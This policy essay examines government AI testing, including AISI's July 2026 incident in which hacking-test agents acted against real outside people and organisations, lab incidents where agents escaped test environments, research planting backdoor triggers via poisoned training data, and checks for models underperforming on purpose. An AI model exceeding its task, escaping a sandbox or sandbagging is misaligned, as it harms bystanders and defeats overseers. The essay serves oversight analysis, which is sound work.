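In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. This happened without any theft of model weights. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and run them with some of the models' safety filters off, because a real attacker could have the same tools.

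AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, says the institute ran the challenge 122 times on several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging which model was more likely to do this would also require knowing how many runs each had.

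AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. But the tests had begun on July 25, so some of the actions may have gone unnoticed for days. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that, according to AISI, no agent had escaped from its sandbox and there was no evidence of real-world harm. The lack of an escape is not very reassuring, since the testers had chosen to leave the sandbox's internet connection open.

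AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that AISI could resume most of its testing. AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The NCSC helped with this work, which AISI calls a first phase. AISI's loss of early access to American models that autumn was a separate event.

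Live monitoring was an obvious addition. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the summer's incidents that detecting such incidents afterwards wouldn't be enough. The new internet controls are more of a compromise. An agent without full internet access can do less harm, but its score may understate what a criminal could do with the same model. AISI could put copies of useful websites and software in the sandbox, though this would take more work and might still leave out something the agent needed.

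On October 23, AISI also published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in the incident and what this meant for the oversight of models.

### Similar failures at the companies

Developers and their contractors also lost control of agents in 2026. SC Media's commentary on these incidents, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, notes that they had different causes.

| Test | Who ran the test environment | Access to the internet | What went wrong |
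|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking challenge | AISI | Deliberate | Agents went beyond their task |
| Three incidents with Anthropic's models | An outside company | Accidental | Someone had set up the environment wrongly |
| OpenAI's test with Irregular | Irregular, a testing company | Accidental | The supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet |
| OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Restricted | Agents escaped through an unknown software flaw |

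Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. AISI had 10 in 122, a rate thousands of times higher. The difference is a poor measure of how careful each was, because Anthropic's total covers many different tests, most of which presumably had no route to the internet, while AISI's covers one challenge run with internet access.

Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all stemmed from the same fault in one test scenario. A contractor's mistake can therefore affect several companies at once, and could affect a government that bought the same test. SC Media's commentary recommends that evaluators record the setup of every run, so that they can tell clients months later whether a fault affected their results. Governments that hire contractors could easily require this in their contracts.

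Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and announced on August 31 that they had resumed. It had built software to recognise when a model was trying to escape from a test. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. A government that ran Anthropic's weights on its own machines would presumably lack this protection unless it installed something similar.

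*Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* (Dey) reports a similar incident at Meta and describes Anthropic's new conditions for outsiders who test models with reduced cyber safeguards. These testers must use isolated systems that have no internet access by default, check their security before the test and watch the model throughout. These conditions are reasonable, but they also give a company another reason to refuse a tester it doesn't like.

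A public standard would make such refusals easier to challenge. On October 16, CAISSI and two other US agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, agents should be able to reach only approved network addresses, and after an incident testers should check that their monitoring and shutdown systems work before they restart an agent. The agencies also recommend paying particular attention to any way an agent could copy model weights. A government machine that held closed weights and also ran agents would have to both protect the weights and contain the agents, because an agent might copy the weights itself.

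### What each side can draw from these events

Supporters of state testing can point out that AISI discovered its own incident, published a report within a week and got help from the national cyber agency. They can also argue that officials who have to respond to dangerous agents need experience handling them. But the pause left AISI unable, for about two months, to run the tests that would matter most in a cyber emergency. That makes it harder to claim that a standing team can always answer quickly.

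Those who prefer a legal right of access have a good argument for leaving the weights with the developer, since the government then doesn't have to protect a copy and the developer can cut off the model if a test goes wrong. But this doesn't justify letting the developer run the rest of the test. The location of the weights caused none of the four failures in the table, and two of them happened in environments that companies had hired others to run.

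Advocates of outside evaluators can cite METR and Redwood's summer trial at OpenAI, but Irregular's mistake shows that specialists need checking too.

A developer can reasonably refuse to send its weights to a government that can't yet protect them. The July incident would be a much weaker reason to refuse AISI access to a model on the developer's own servers, unless the developer held its contractors and its own staff to the same standard.

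## Publicly trained reference models as baselines

A reference model is trained with public money and fully documented, so that testers can use it as a known standard for checking tests and comparing other models. A government that trained its own could publish it without exposing any company's weights. The model would be weaker than the best commercial ones, but testers would know exactly what had gone into it. Laboratories already check their instruments against similar standards, such as the metal samples of certified composition that NIST sells.

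An open-weight model doesn't meet this standard, because its developer releases only the finished weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should release the whole "model flow", which also includes the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). Most of the team work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that releases all of these for its Olmo models.

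### What known training data add to a test

A tester who suspects that Olmo has memorized the answer to a test question can search its training data for the question. Anthropic and DeepSeek don't publish their training data, so testers can't check their models this way.

Ettinger and colleagues give an example of how badly leaked benchmark questions can mislead people. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, so its scores should improve only if the rewards are related to correctness. But if the model has already seen the benchmark in training, meaningless rewards can raise its scores as much as real ones, and someone unaware of the leak might credit the new training method. To avoid this, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the questions in some of their reinforcement-learning experiments and the text the model had learned from earlier.

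If a test question is in Olmo's web data, companies that collect the same pages may well have it too, but Olmo's data can't show what a company trained its own model on.

Testers could learn more by training two copies of a late checkpoint a little further on the same text, adding the test questions for only one of them. The difference between the two scores would show how much a leak raises scores on that test. The testers could also try out methods of detecting leaks, since they would know which copy was trained on the questions. AISI could even do this with its secret tasks, if it ran the training on a machine it trusted and never released the copy trained on them.

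Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Apertus, Switzerland's public model. In *Apertus*, they list synthetic data for research on poisoning and memorisation among their training material, and they have published the set. They also used a training method that skips some tokens in each passage so the model can't learn it word for word. They report that this worked even on text the model had seen 128 times, which they could measure only because they knew how often each passage appeared.

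A reference model might also have helped to settle the dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 90% on a public set of science questions but only 44% on the American centre's private programming test. The private test is harder, so some of that gap is innocent. A tester can allow for this by subtracting the same gap for another model:

E = (A_public − A_private) − (R_public − R_private),

where A is the score of the model under suspicion and R is the score of the comparison model. Opus 4.6 scored 91% and 60% on the same two tests, so E is 46 − 31 = 15 points. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Opus had seen the public questions either. If it had, its own gap would be too wide and E would be too small. A reference model known not to have seen either test would remove that doubt. It wouldn't prove a leak, because V4 Pro may simply be better at science than at programming.

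Testers can also use a documented family of models to identify a poor test. Ai2 found that small models often score no better than chance on some tasks, and that the differences between them can be too small to tell from noise. In response, it grouped similar tasks, added questions to the noisy ones and dropped some tasks. A government tester could run a new test on a series of checkpoints from one model. If the score jumps up and down while the model is steadily improving, the test probably needs more questions.

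### Experiments on a model with a known fault

Testing finished models can't answer every question about AI safety. To study data poisoning, for example, researchers have to poison models of their own so they know exactly what harmful text went in.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it write gibberish whenever it was given a trigger phrase. The researchers trained each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times, to check that the results weren't due to chance.

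At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models given the standard amount of data, but this didn't protect them. Researchers had previously assumed an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

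The study is weaker evidence of what a government can do alone. A senior official has cited it as AISI's work on Isambard-AI, but the paper only partly supports this. Javier Rando, who was affiliated with Anthropic and ETH Zurich, trained the 72 models and designed and ran the experiments on them, with advice from two colleagues at Anthropic. Souly and colleagues thank the team that runs Isambard-AI but don't link the machine to any particular experiment, so it is unclear where the 72 models were trained.

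AISI's own part of the work relied on what was in effect a reference model. Alexandra Souly of AISI designed and ran most of the other experiments, several of which used Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit EleutherAI. Training a model from scratch for each experiment would have cost too much. Because EleutherAI had published Pythia's code and checkpoints, the researchers could start from a checkpoint halfway through the original training, add poisoned text and continue training exactly as EleutherAI had. They did this on Baskerville, a publicly funded computer at the University of Birmingham. In these experiments the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

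The largest of the 72 models is tiny compared with a frontier model of perhaps a trillion parameters. The gibberish attack is also much simpler than, for example, teaching an agent to sabotage its user's work. Companies also train their models further before releasing them. In the researchers' tests, the planted behaviour didn't survive that further training, although a different team found that it could in larger models.

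### Forecasting from a family of small models

An overseer could also use a family of reference models to judge whether a company's results are plausible. It would train several models of increasing size by the same method, test each one and draw a line through the scores. If a company said its new model was trained with ten times as much computation as the last one but was no better at hacking, the line would show how surprising that was. A large shortfall could be a reason to check for poor elicitation or a model that was underperforming on purpose.

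Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, shows that smaller models' scores can predict a larger model's score over a small range of sizes. Olmicro is a family of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 fitted a line to the scores of the four smaller models, and it predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

However, Ai2 predicted only a small step up in size, since its largest model has only about twice as many parameters as the next largest. On Ai2's set of tests, the average score rose from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest. A straight line through those two scores rises about 29 points for every tenfold increase in size. Extending it would give a model of 27 billion parameters a score of about 86 and a model of 270 billion parameters about 115, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100. In that case the gains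 must shrink at some size, but the small models' results can't show at what size.

Frontier models are also much further away than that. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The largest Olmicro model learned from 5.27 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.5 × 10^22 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, which is almost 6,000 times as much as Olmicro.

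The line also applies only to models trained in the same way. Apertus took about six times as much computation as the main training run of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. But when Ai2 tested both teams' models on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, Apertus scored 0.1% and the improved Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1%. Most of the difference probably comes from later training, in which Ai2 taught its model to reason at length before answering. A regulator who had only Apertus's curve would have found Olmo's score implausible.

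Companies don't publish their training methods, so an overseer with a forecast would have to ask for them. The forecast could help the overseer decide what to ask, but it would be poor evidence that a company was hiding something.

### The public and fully open models that exist

Apertus is the clearest example of a reference model built by public institutions. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in 2025. They trained it on Alps, the centre's public supercomputer in Lugano, which has 10,752 GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI.

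| Model | Parameters | Training data | Chips used | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | 8 billion and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Weights, checkpoints, code and scripts for rebuilding the data |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 billion and 32 billion | Up to about 6 trillion tokens | Up to 1,024 H100s | Weights, checkpoints, code and the data themselves |
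| Olmicro (2026) | Five sizes, up to 2.7 billion | Up to 5.27 trillion tokens | Up to 128 B300s | Weights, 1,707 checkpoints, code and data |

Olmo is more convenient than Apertus for checking for leaks, because Ai2 has published the text it trained Olmo on. Anyone who wants to search most of Apertus's training data first has to rebuild it from public sources.

The Swiss team behind Apertus designed its training data to comply with the EU's AI Act. It left out pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, including pages crawled before the owners asked. Apertus could therefore be useful to the AI Office regardless of its abilities. The office has asked more than 30 companies why they haven't published detailed summaries of their training data, and it can point to Apertus as a large model whose developers documented theirs.

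The additions in Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, include reasoning and support for inputs other than text, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads in the first year but says weaknesses on key tasks still limit how well the model can compete. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* says the next version is already training on Alps and should appear in 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it will be the largest model they can train on their own machines.

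Some of the money behind Ai2's newer work is public, though Olmo isn't a state model. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page records that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded the institute a combined $152 million in August 2025 to build open models for scientific research. This is probably the nearest American equivalent to Apertus, although Nvidia sells the chips and makes its own language models.

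BritLLM, a project led from University College London, has used Isambard-AI to train multilingual models. It aims to produce open models that suit British needs, along with data for training and testing them. Britain's other candidate, Lumen Sovereign, is less suitable. It is a coding model that Cosine, a company backed by the government's Sovereign AI programme, planned to deliver in late 2026. Hazell presents it as a model for banks, defence companies and other customers that can't risk a foreign government switching off their AI. These customers need a model that works and stays available, and have little reason to want every checkpoint published.

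In the EU, national projects have started to build on Ai2's work. Ai2 reported in July 2026 that Danish Foundation Models was using FlexOlmo, a design that lets several organisations contribute to a model without pooling their sensitive data. This design may suit a country with useful data in its hospitals and ministries, but the resulting reference model would be less transparent because outsiders couldn't inspect all of its training data.

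### Who wants public models for oversight

Most arguments for public models aren't about oversight. Schlag said in Zurich that Switzerland needs its own AI because access to foreign models isn't guaranteed. The American funding is for science, and Lumen Sovereign is for industry.

Campaigners for "public AI" have broader aims, but they too are mainly interested in models that people will use. Davies and Vipra summarise three versions of the idea. The Mozilla Foundation wants shared resources, attention to people the market neglects, and uses of AI that companies have little incentive to develop. The Public AI network wants affordable access for everyone, public control over development and a guarantee that the results stay public. Common Wealth, a think tank, wants the public to own AI itself. A reference model for testers could fit Mozilla's last aim, since no company has much reason to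 pay for one, but none of these groups is mainly asking for one.

BritLLM comes a little closer. Pontus Stenetorp, the UCL professor who described the project for the University of Bristol, said it would also measure how suitable other organisations' models are, including commercial ones. That is a kind of testing, but it assesses whether the models suit Britain, not whether they are dangerous.

Ai2 makes the most direct case, arguing in a July 2026 post that fully open models are essential to independent scrutiny. It added in November that outsiders had used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, among other problems that would have stayed hidden in a closed system. These findings illustrate well what researchers can do with an open model, but they don't show that a closed model has the same faults. Ai2 also has an obvious interest in persuading people that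 open models are worth paying for.

Few people seem to have proposed that a government train a model specifically to help its testers. The idea mostly extends what researchers already do with Pythia and Olmo. No government has said how often it would update such a model or which agency would maintain it.

### What it would cost to train one on Isambard-AI

The time needed for a training run is

T = C ÷ (n × p × u),

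where C is the number of operations, n is the number of chips, p is the most operations each chip can do in a second, and u is the share of that maximum which the run achieves in practice. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. (The machine's advertised 21 exaFLOPS is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.) If u is 40%, the whole machine does

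5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second.

A training run the size of GPT-4's, estimated at 2 × 10^25 operations, would then take about 106 days. One the size of Grok 4's, estimated at 5 × 10^26, would take more than seven years.

The 40% is optimistic. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and around 6 million chip-hours, which works out at 31% of the same maximum. The 31% doesn't account for crashes or the time spent loading the model. They think a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is equivalent to 21%.

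| Training run | Operations | Time at 40% | Time at 31% | Time at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 models in the poisoning study | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 days | 1.7 days | 2.5 days |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.74 × 10^24 | 36 days | 46 days | 68 days |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 106 days | 136 days | 201 days |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 7.3 years | 9.3 years | 13.7 years |

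The figure for the poisoning study comes from applying the rule of thumb to each of the 72 models, and small models may use the chips less efficiently. All the times assume that nobody else is using Isambard-AI. They cover only the final training run, not the failed attempts and smaller experiments before it.

Even at 40%, a model on the scale of GPT-4 would take about 14 million chip-hours, or more than a quarter of the machine's capacity for a year. At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour used earlier, that is worth about $42 million, roughly half of AISI's annual funding. Britain's model would use as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, although better training methods should make it a good deal more capable. Training a model the size of Grok 4 on this machine is not feasible.

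Training smaller models is more feasible. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 1.4 million chip-hours, the most a single project can get in one of the ordinary calls for time on Isambard-AI. The 72 poisoned models would need between 175,000 and 330,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what Isambard-AI supplies in a year. AISI could probably run a study of that size within its own allocation, without Anthropic.

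Staffing may be a harder problem than hardware. The Swiss engineers had to deal with a faulty driver, operating system crashes and a storage system that couldn't keep up. The Apertus report credits more than 100 people. A testing institute that set out to train a large model would need some of the same engineers who keep its tests running.

### What a weaker model can and can't tell an overseer

One objection to using public models as baselines is that the abilities governments worry about most appear only in the strongest models. AISI couldn't learn from any of the public models what Mythos 5.1 might do to a company's network. The public models are also uneven, as shown by the scores Ai2 published for models of broadly similar size. The Apertus scores are for its first version, which hadn't been trained to reason at length.

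| Test | Apertus, 70 billion | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.2 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.9 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.1 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.7 | 83.3 | 90.2 |

Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and Apertus did barely better. A tester therefore couldn't use Apertus to find out whether some of the questions were faulty or whether a leak had made them easier.

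The American centre's model of ability and difficulty shows roughly how quickly this problem grows. The information one attempt gives about a task's difficulty is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is largest when the model succeeds half the time. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 1,000 points weaker on the centre's scale would solve it about once in 244 tries, and the tester would need around 60 times as many attempts to learn as much. For some tests, no number of attempts would help. Testers can't, for example, use a model that never recognises a test to find out whether a scenario looks realistic enough to fool one that often does.

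Supporters can reply that calibration doesn't require the reference model to be as good as the model under test. A tester can use a weaker model to check whether the grading works, whether a score is mostly noise and whether a method for detecting leaks gives false alarms. The poisoning result came entirely from small models, and it still gives companies a reason to check their data more carefully. But a method of catching deception or deliberate underperformance that succeeds on a small model still has to be tested on stronger models, which may hide what they are doing in ways the small one couldn't.

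Reference models also go out of date. Pythia, which AISI's researchers found so useful, dates from 2023, and Ai2 points out that even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU. Pythia models can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, far too few for a modern agent test. A government would have to replace its reference models every year or two and keep the old ones so that results remained comparable.

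Downloading an open-weight model is cheaper and gets the tester much closer to the frontier. The best ones are only a few months behind on cyberattacks. Testers can also give such a model a fault by training it further, as Souly and colleagues did when they taught Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Downloading is the better choice for most experiments on strong models, but testers can't check what the model learned before they downloaded it. For some models, including Qwen 3 32B, the open-weight model in the table, the developer also hasn't released the version from before the final stages of training, which makes it harder to tell where a behaviour came from.

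The two kinds of model have different uses, and a government doesn't have to train either. Olmo and Apertus are already free to download. Public money would probably do more good paying for families of small models, trained with particular faults or leaks that nobody else has a reason to produce, than paying for one large national model. A training run on the scale of GPT-4 would be easier to justify if Britain also wanted the model for other purposes and let AISI decide from the start which data and checkpoints to keep.

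## Whether owning the machines makes findings independent

A government could own the computer, the tests and even the baseline model, and its findings could still depend on other people. The developer may be able to influence a result, the government of the day may decide whether the public sees it, and a second tester who seems to confirm it may have made the same mistake. A public computer mainly helps to limit the developer's influence.

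A tester with its own machine can test an open-weight model without the developer's involvement. Two testers with separate machines can also each set up the same model independently, so that one configuration mistake doesn't mislead both. AISI and its American counterpart didn't have that option with Kimi K3, because its weights weren't yet public. But owning a computer doesn't give an institute the right to publish its findings or protect it from faults in tests it shares with others.

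### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

In 2026 the White House tightened its control over CAISI without taking away the centre's ability to test. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. In May, White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put President Trump's executive order on AI testing into effect. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. It relies on unnamed sources, who said the centre was still testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had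 given a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI supported the centre, even though the centre tests its models. The company may have preferred a civilian tester it already knew to security agencies that might delay its releases.

Congress was asking about the stop by June, earlier than the August date the Associated Press gives. In a letter of June 26, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

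The centre lost another director in July, when Chris Fall left after three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls his departure a resignation in one part of a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and an ouster in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the centre's acting director.

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask which agencies judge the risks of AI models, what part the centre plays and whether outside experts can help with the benchmarking (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Ten days later, Khanna wrote to Lutnick, asking him to justify the stop. He was particularly concerned that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as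 appropriate". The centre's July report on GLM-5.2 has sections on the model's abilities, security and safeguards, but none on censorship.

The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on October 12. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Six months earlier, well before the publication stop, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 8, two former officials describe a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

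The centre continued to publish reports on Chinese models, so the same article's claim that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad. On November 24 the centre also asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.

If the centre is allowed to report on Chinese models but not on American ones, the public will get a lopsided picture even if every report is accurate. The reports on Chinese models include scores for American models, but mainly for comparison. A larger computer would not have corrected this, because the centre could already run the tests.

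Outsiders have also struggled to learn how the government's new testing framework works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. The two sides had reached an agreement in September.

### For and against moving the centre's leaders

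A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Some evidence supports this, since the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the June export controls. A tester that the White House consults early could do more good than one whose reports arrive after the decision. The Associated Press reports that others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

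Critics worry that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the centre had been able to share its findings with other researchers as a civilian agency, and that this would probably end if security agencies had more control.

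The coordination problem is a good reason for the centre's officials to attend White House meetings, but a much weaker reason for them to report to Cairncross, who had told the centre to stop publishing. They could brief the White House while still reporting to NIST.

The centre was never politically neutral, though. NIST says its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. A director with complete freedom to publish would still have to serve those goals.

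AISI is part of a government department too, and a minister could probably give it the same instruction. So far it has had real freedom. For example, it published an account of its own agents' attacks on outsiders within a week of discovering them. But a public computer could make it slightly more dependent on ministers, because its parent department also helps to govern Isambard-AI. The White House request to withhold models from AISI showed that it isn't protected from other governments either.

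### When two testers miss the same ability

Having a second institute test the same model can guard against both political pressure and ordinary mistakes. This helps less if the two institutes tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each tester has a probability p of missing a dangerous ability that a model really has. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then by definition

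ρ = [P(both miss) − p²] ÷ [p(1 − p)],

and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each tester has a 20% chance of missing an ability and their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12). Adding the second tester then cuts the risk of a miss by 8 percentage points, half the 16 points that an independent tester would cut.

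A less skilled second tester can be more useful if its mistakes differ from the first tester's. The table assumes that the first tester misses the ability 20% of the time.

| Second tester | Chance that nobody finds the ability |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Misses 20% of the time, errors correlated at 0.5 | 12% |
| Misses 40% of the time, independent errors | 8% |
| Misses 20% of the time, independent errors | 4% |

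Even an independent tester that missed the ability 60% of the time would do as well as the skilled tester with correlated errors, since 0.2 × 0.6 is also 0.12.

A correlation of 0.5 could come from a single shared fault. Suppose a flaw in shared software hides the ability from every tester in one case out of nine, and each tester otherwise has its own 10% chance of missing it. Each tester then misses the ability with probability 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 20%, and two testers both miss it with probability 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.01 = 12%, as before. Adding a third tester with the same software would reduce the risk only to about 11.2%, while three independent testers, each with a 20% chance of missing the ability, would all miss it less than 1% of the time. Even a hundred testers using the shared software couldn't get the risk below 11.1%.

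These probabilities are illustrative. A government would find it hard to estimate ρ because it rarely learns which abilities every tester missed.

### What testers share when their machines are separate

Some of the sharing is deliberate. The assessment of Kimi K3 carries the names of two governments, but it reports one joint set of tests, so it shouldn't count as two findings that agree.

Testers also share software. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's scientific reasoning with a benchmark that OpenAI had developed. It ran the version AISI offers for Inspect and had a model grade the short answers. If AISI ran the same code on its own supercomputer, a mistake in the answer key or the scoring would affect both institutes' results.

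Public benchmarks can mislead everyone who uses them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. GLM-5.2 was also slightly ahead on two of three mathematics tests. Two institutes that relied on these tests would have agreed that the models were about equal. But on CAISI's private programming test, PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind. The gap also appeared on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, where GLM-5.2 trailed by about 12 points.

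A shared test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. As CAISI points out, the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Any institute that used this test would probably overestimate what the same model could do to a well-defended company.

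Testers who work separately can also share a weakness in method. AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6. They tested it separately and used mostly different tasks, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the joint assessment of Kimi K3. But neither made a full effort to elicit the model's abilities, so both may have underestimated them.

Findings also depend, less obviously, on the language models used as graders. If two institutes use the same company's model and it marks a dangerous chemistry answer as harmless, both will record the same error. The grader may also be biased towards its developer's models.

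Staff may bring the same assumptions from the same former employers. AISI and CAISI both employ people who used to work at OpenAI and may have learned to look for the same dangers.

Isambard-AI and the servers CAISI used for GLM-5.2 all have Nvidia chips. This is probably the least worrying link, because a fault in the chips would be more likely to spoil a model's answers generally than to hide one dangerous ability. CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's own scores, which would probably have caught such a fault.

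### The case for shared tools

Supporters of shared tools reply, with good reason, that more people inspect software that many institutes use, so they are more likely to find its faults, and one correction fixes the problem for everyone. If each government wrote its own software in secret, their mistakes might be less correlated, but they would probably make more of them. In the formula, a rise in p can easily cancel out a fall in ρ. For example, two testers with independent errors that each miss an ability 35% of the time will both miss it about 12% of the time, which is no better than the two correlated testers in the table.

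Shared tools also make different institutes' results comparable, and governments have started to agree on common methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations. CAISI founded the network, whose members are government bodies, in November 2024.

The reply works well for a program like Inspect, because anyone can read the code, but less well for test questions. Thousands of people can inspect a public benchmark, but companies can also train on it, deliberately or not. Secret tests avoid this, but few people can check them for mistakes. So it makes sense for institutes to share the software that runs a test and write at least some of the tasks separately.

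### What would reduce each dependence

Political control is the hardest dependence to reduce by technical means. NIST's description of CAISI's mandate contains no duty to publish. The AI Action Plan's instruction about Chinese censorship came close to one, but the words "as appropriate" left officials free to publish nothing. A stronger duty would set a deadline for publishing, such as 90 days after a test, and require the centre to tell Congress in writing what it was withholding and why. It could exempt classified details and give developers time to fix a dangerous flaw. This would have helped the centre in June far more than extra computing power.

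A protected budget would make it harder to punish a tester for an unwelcome result. CAISSI depends on annual funding from Congress and a short-term loan. The House bill to write CAISSI into law might make it harder to abolish, but a president could still try to replace its director or move its staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would reduce their dependence on developers, but the new body would also need protection from the government.

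Governments have made the most progress with held-out (secret) tests. AISI has its private hacking tasks, and CAISI has PortBench and a test of how easily attackers can hijack an agent. CAISSI has access to DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it developed with Scale AI. But a held-out test gives two governments separate evidence only if they don't both use it. AISI and CAISSI could each withhold some tasks from the other and compare only the final scores.

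For the most important tests, a second team could rewrite the software from a written description, without seeing the first team's code. Both teams would test the same model and investigate every task on which their results differed. CAISI has done something close to this with ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the test, and CAISI rewrote it to run in Inspect. Testers can now compare the two versions, though CAISI may only have wanted a version that worked with its other software.

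Differences between versions of a test can be large enough to matter. CAISI tends to report lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators do, and it thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, agent software and token budgets. Even repeated measurements can differ. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 scored GLM-5.2 at 24%. The difference hardly matters here because both scores are far below the best model's, but it would matter if a model's release depended on scoring below 23%.

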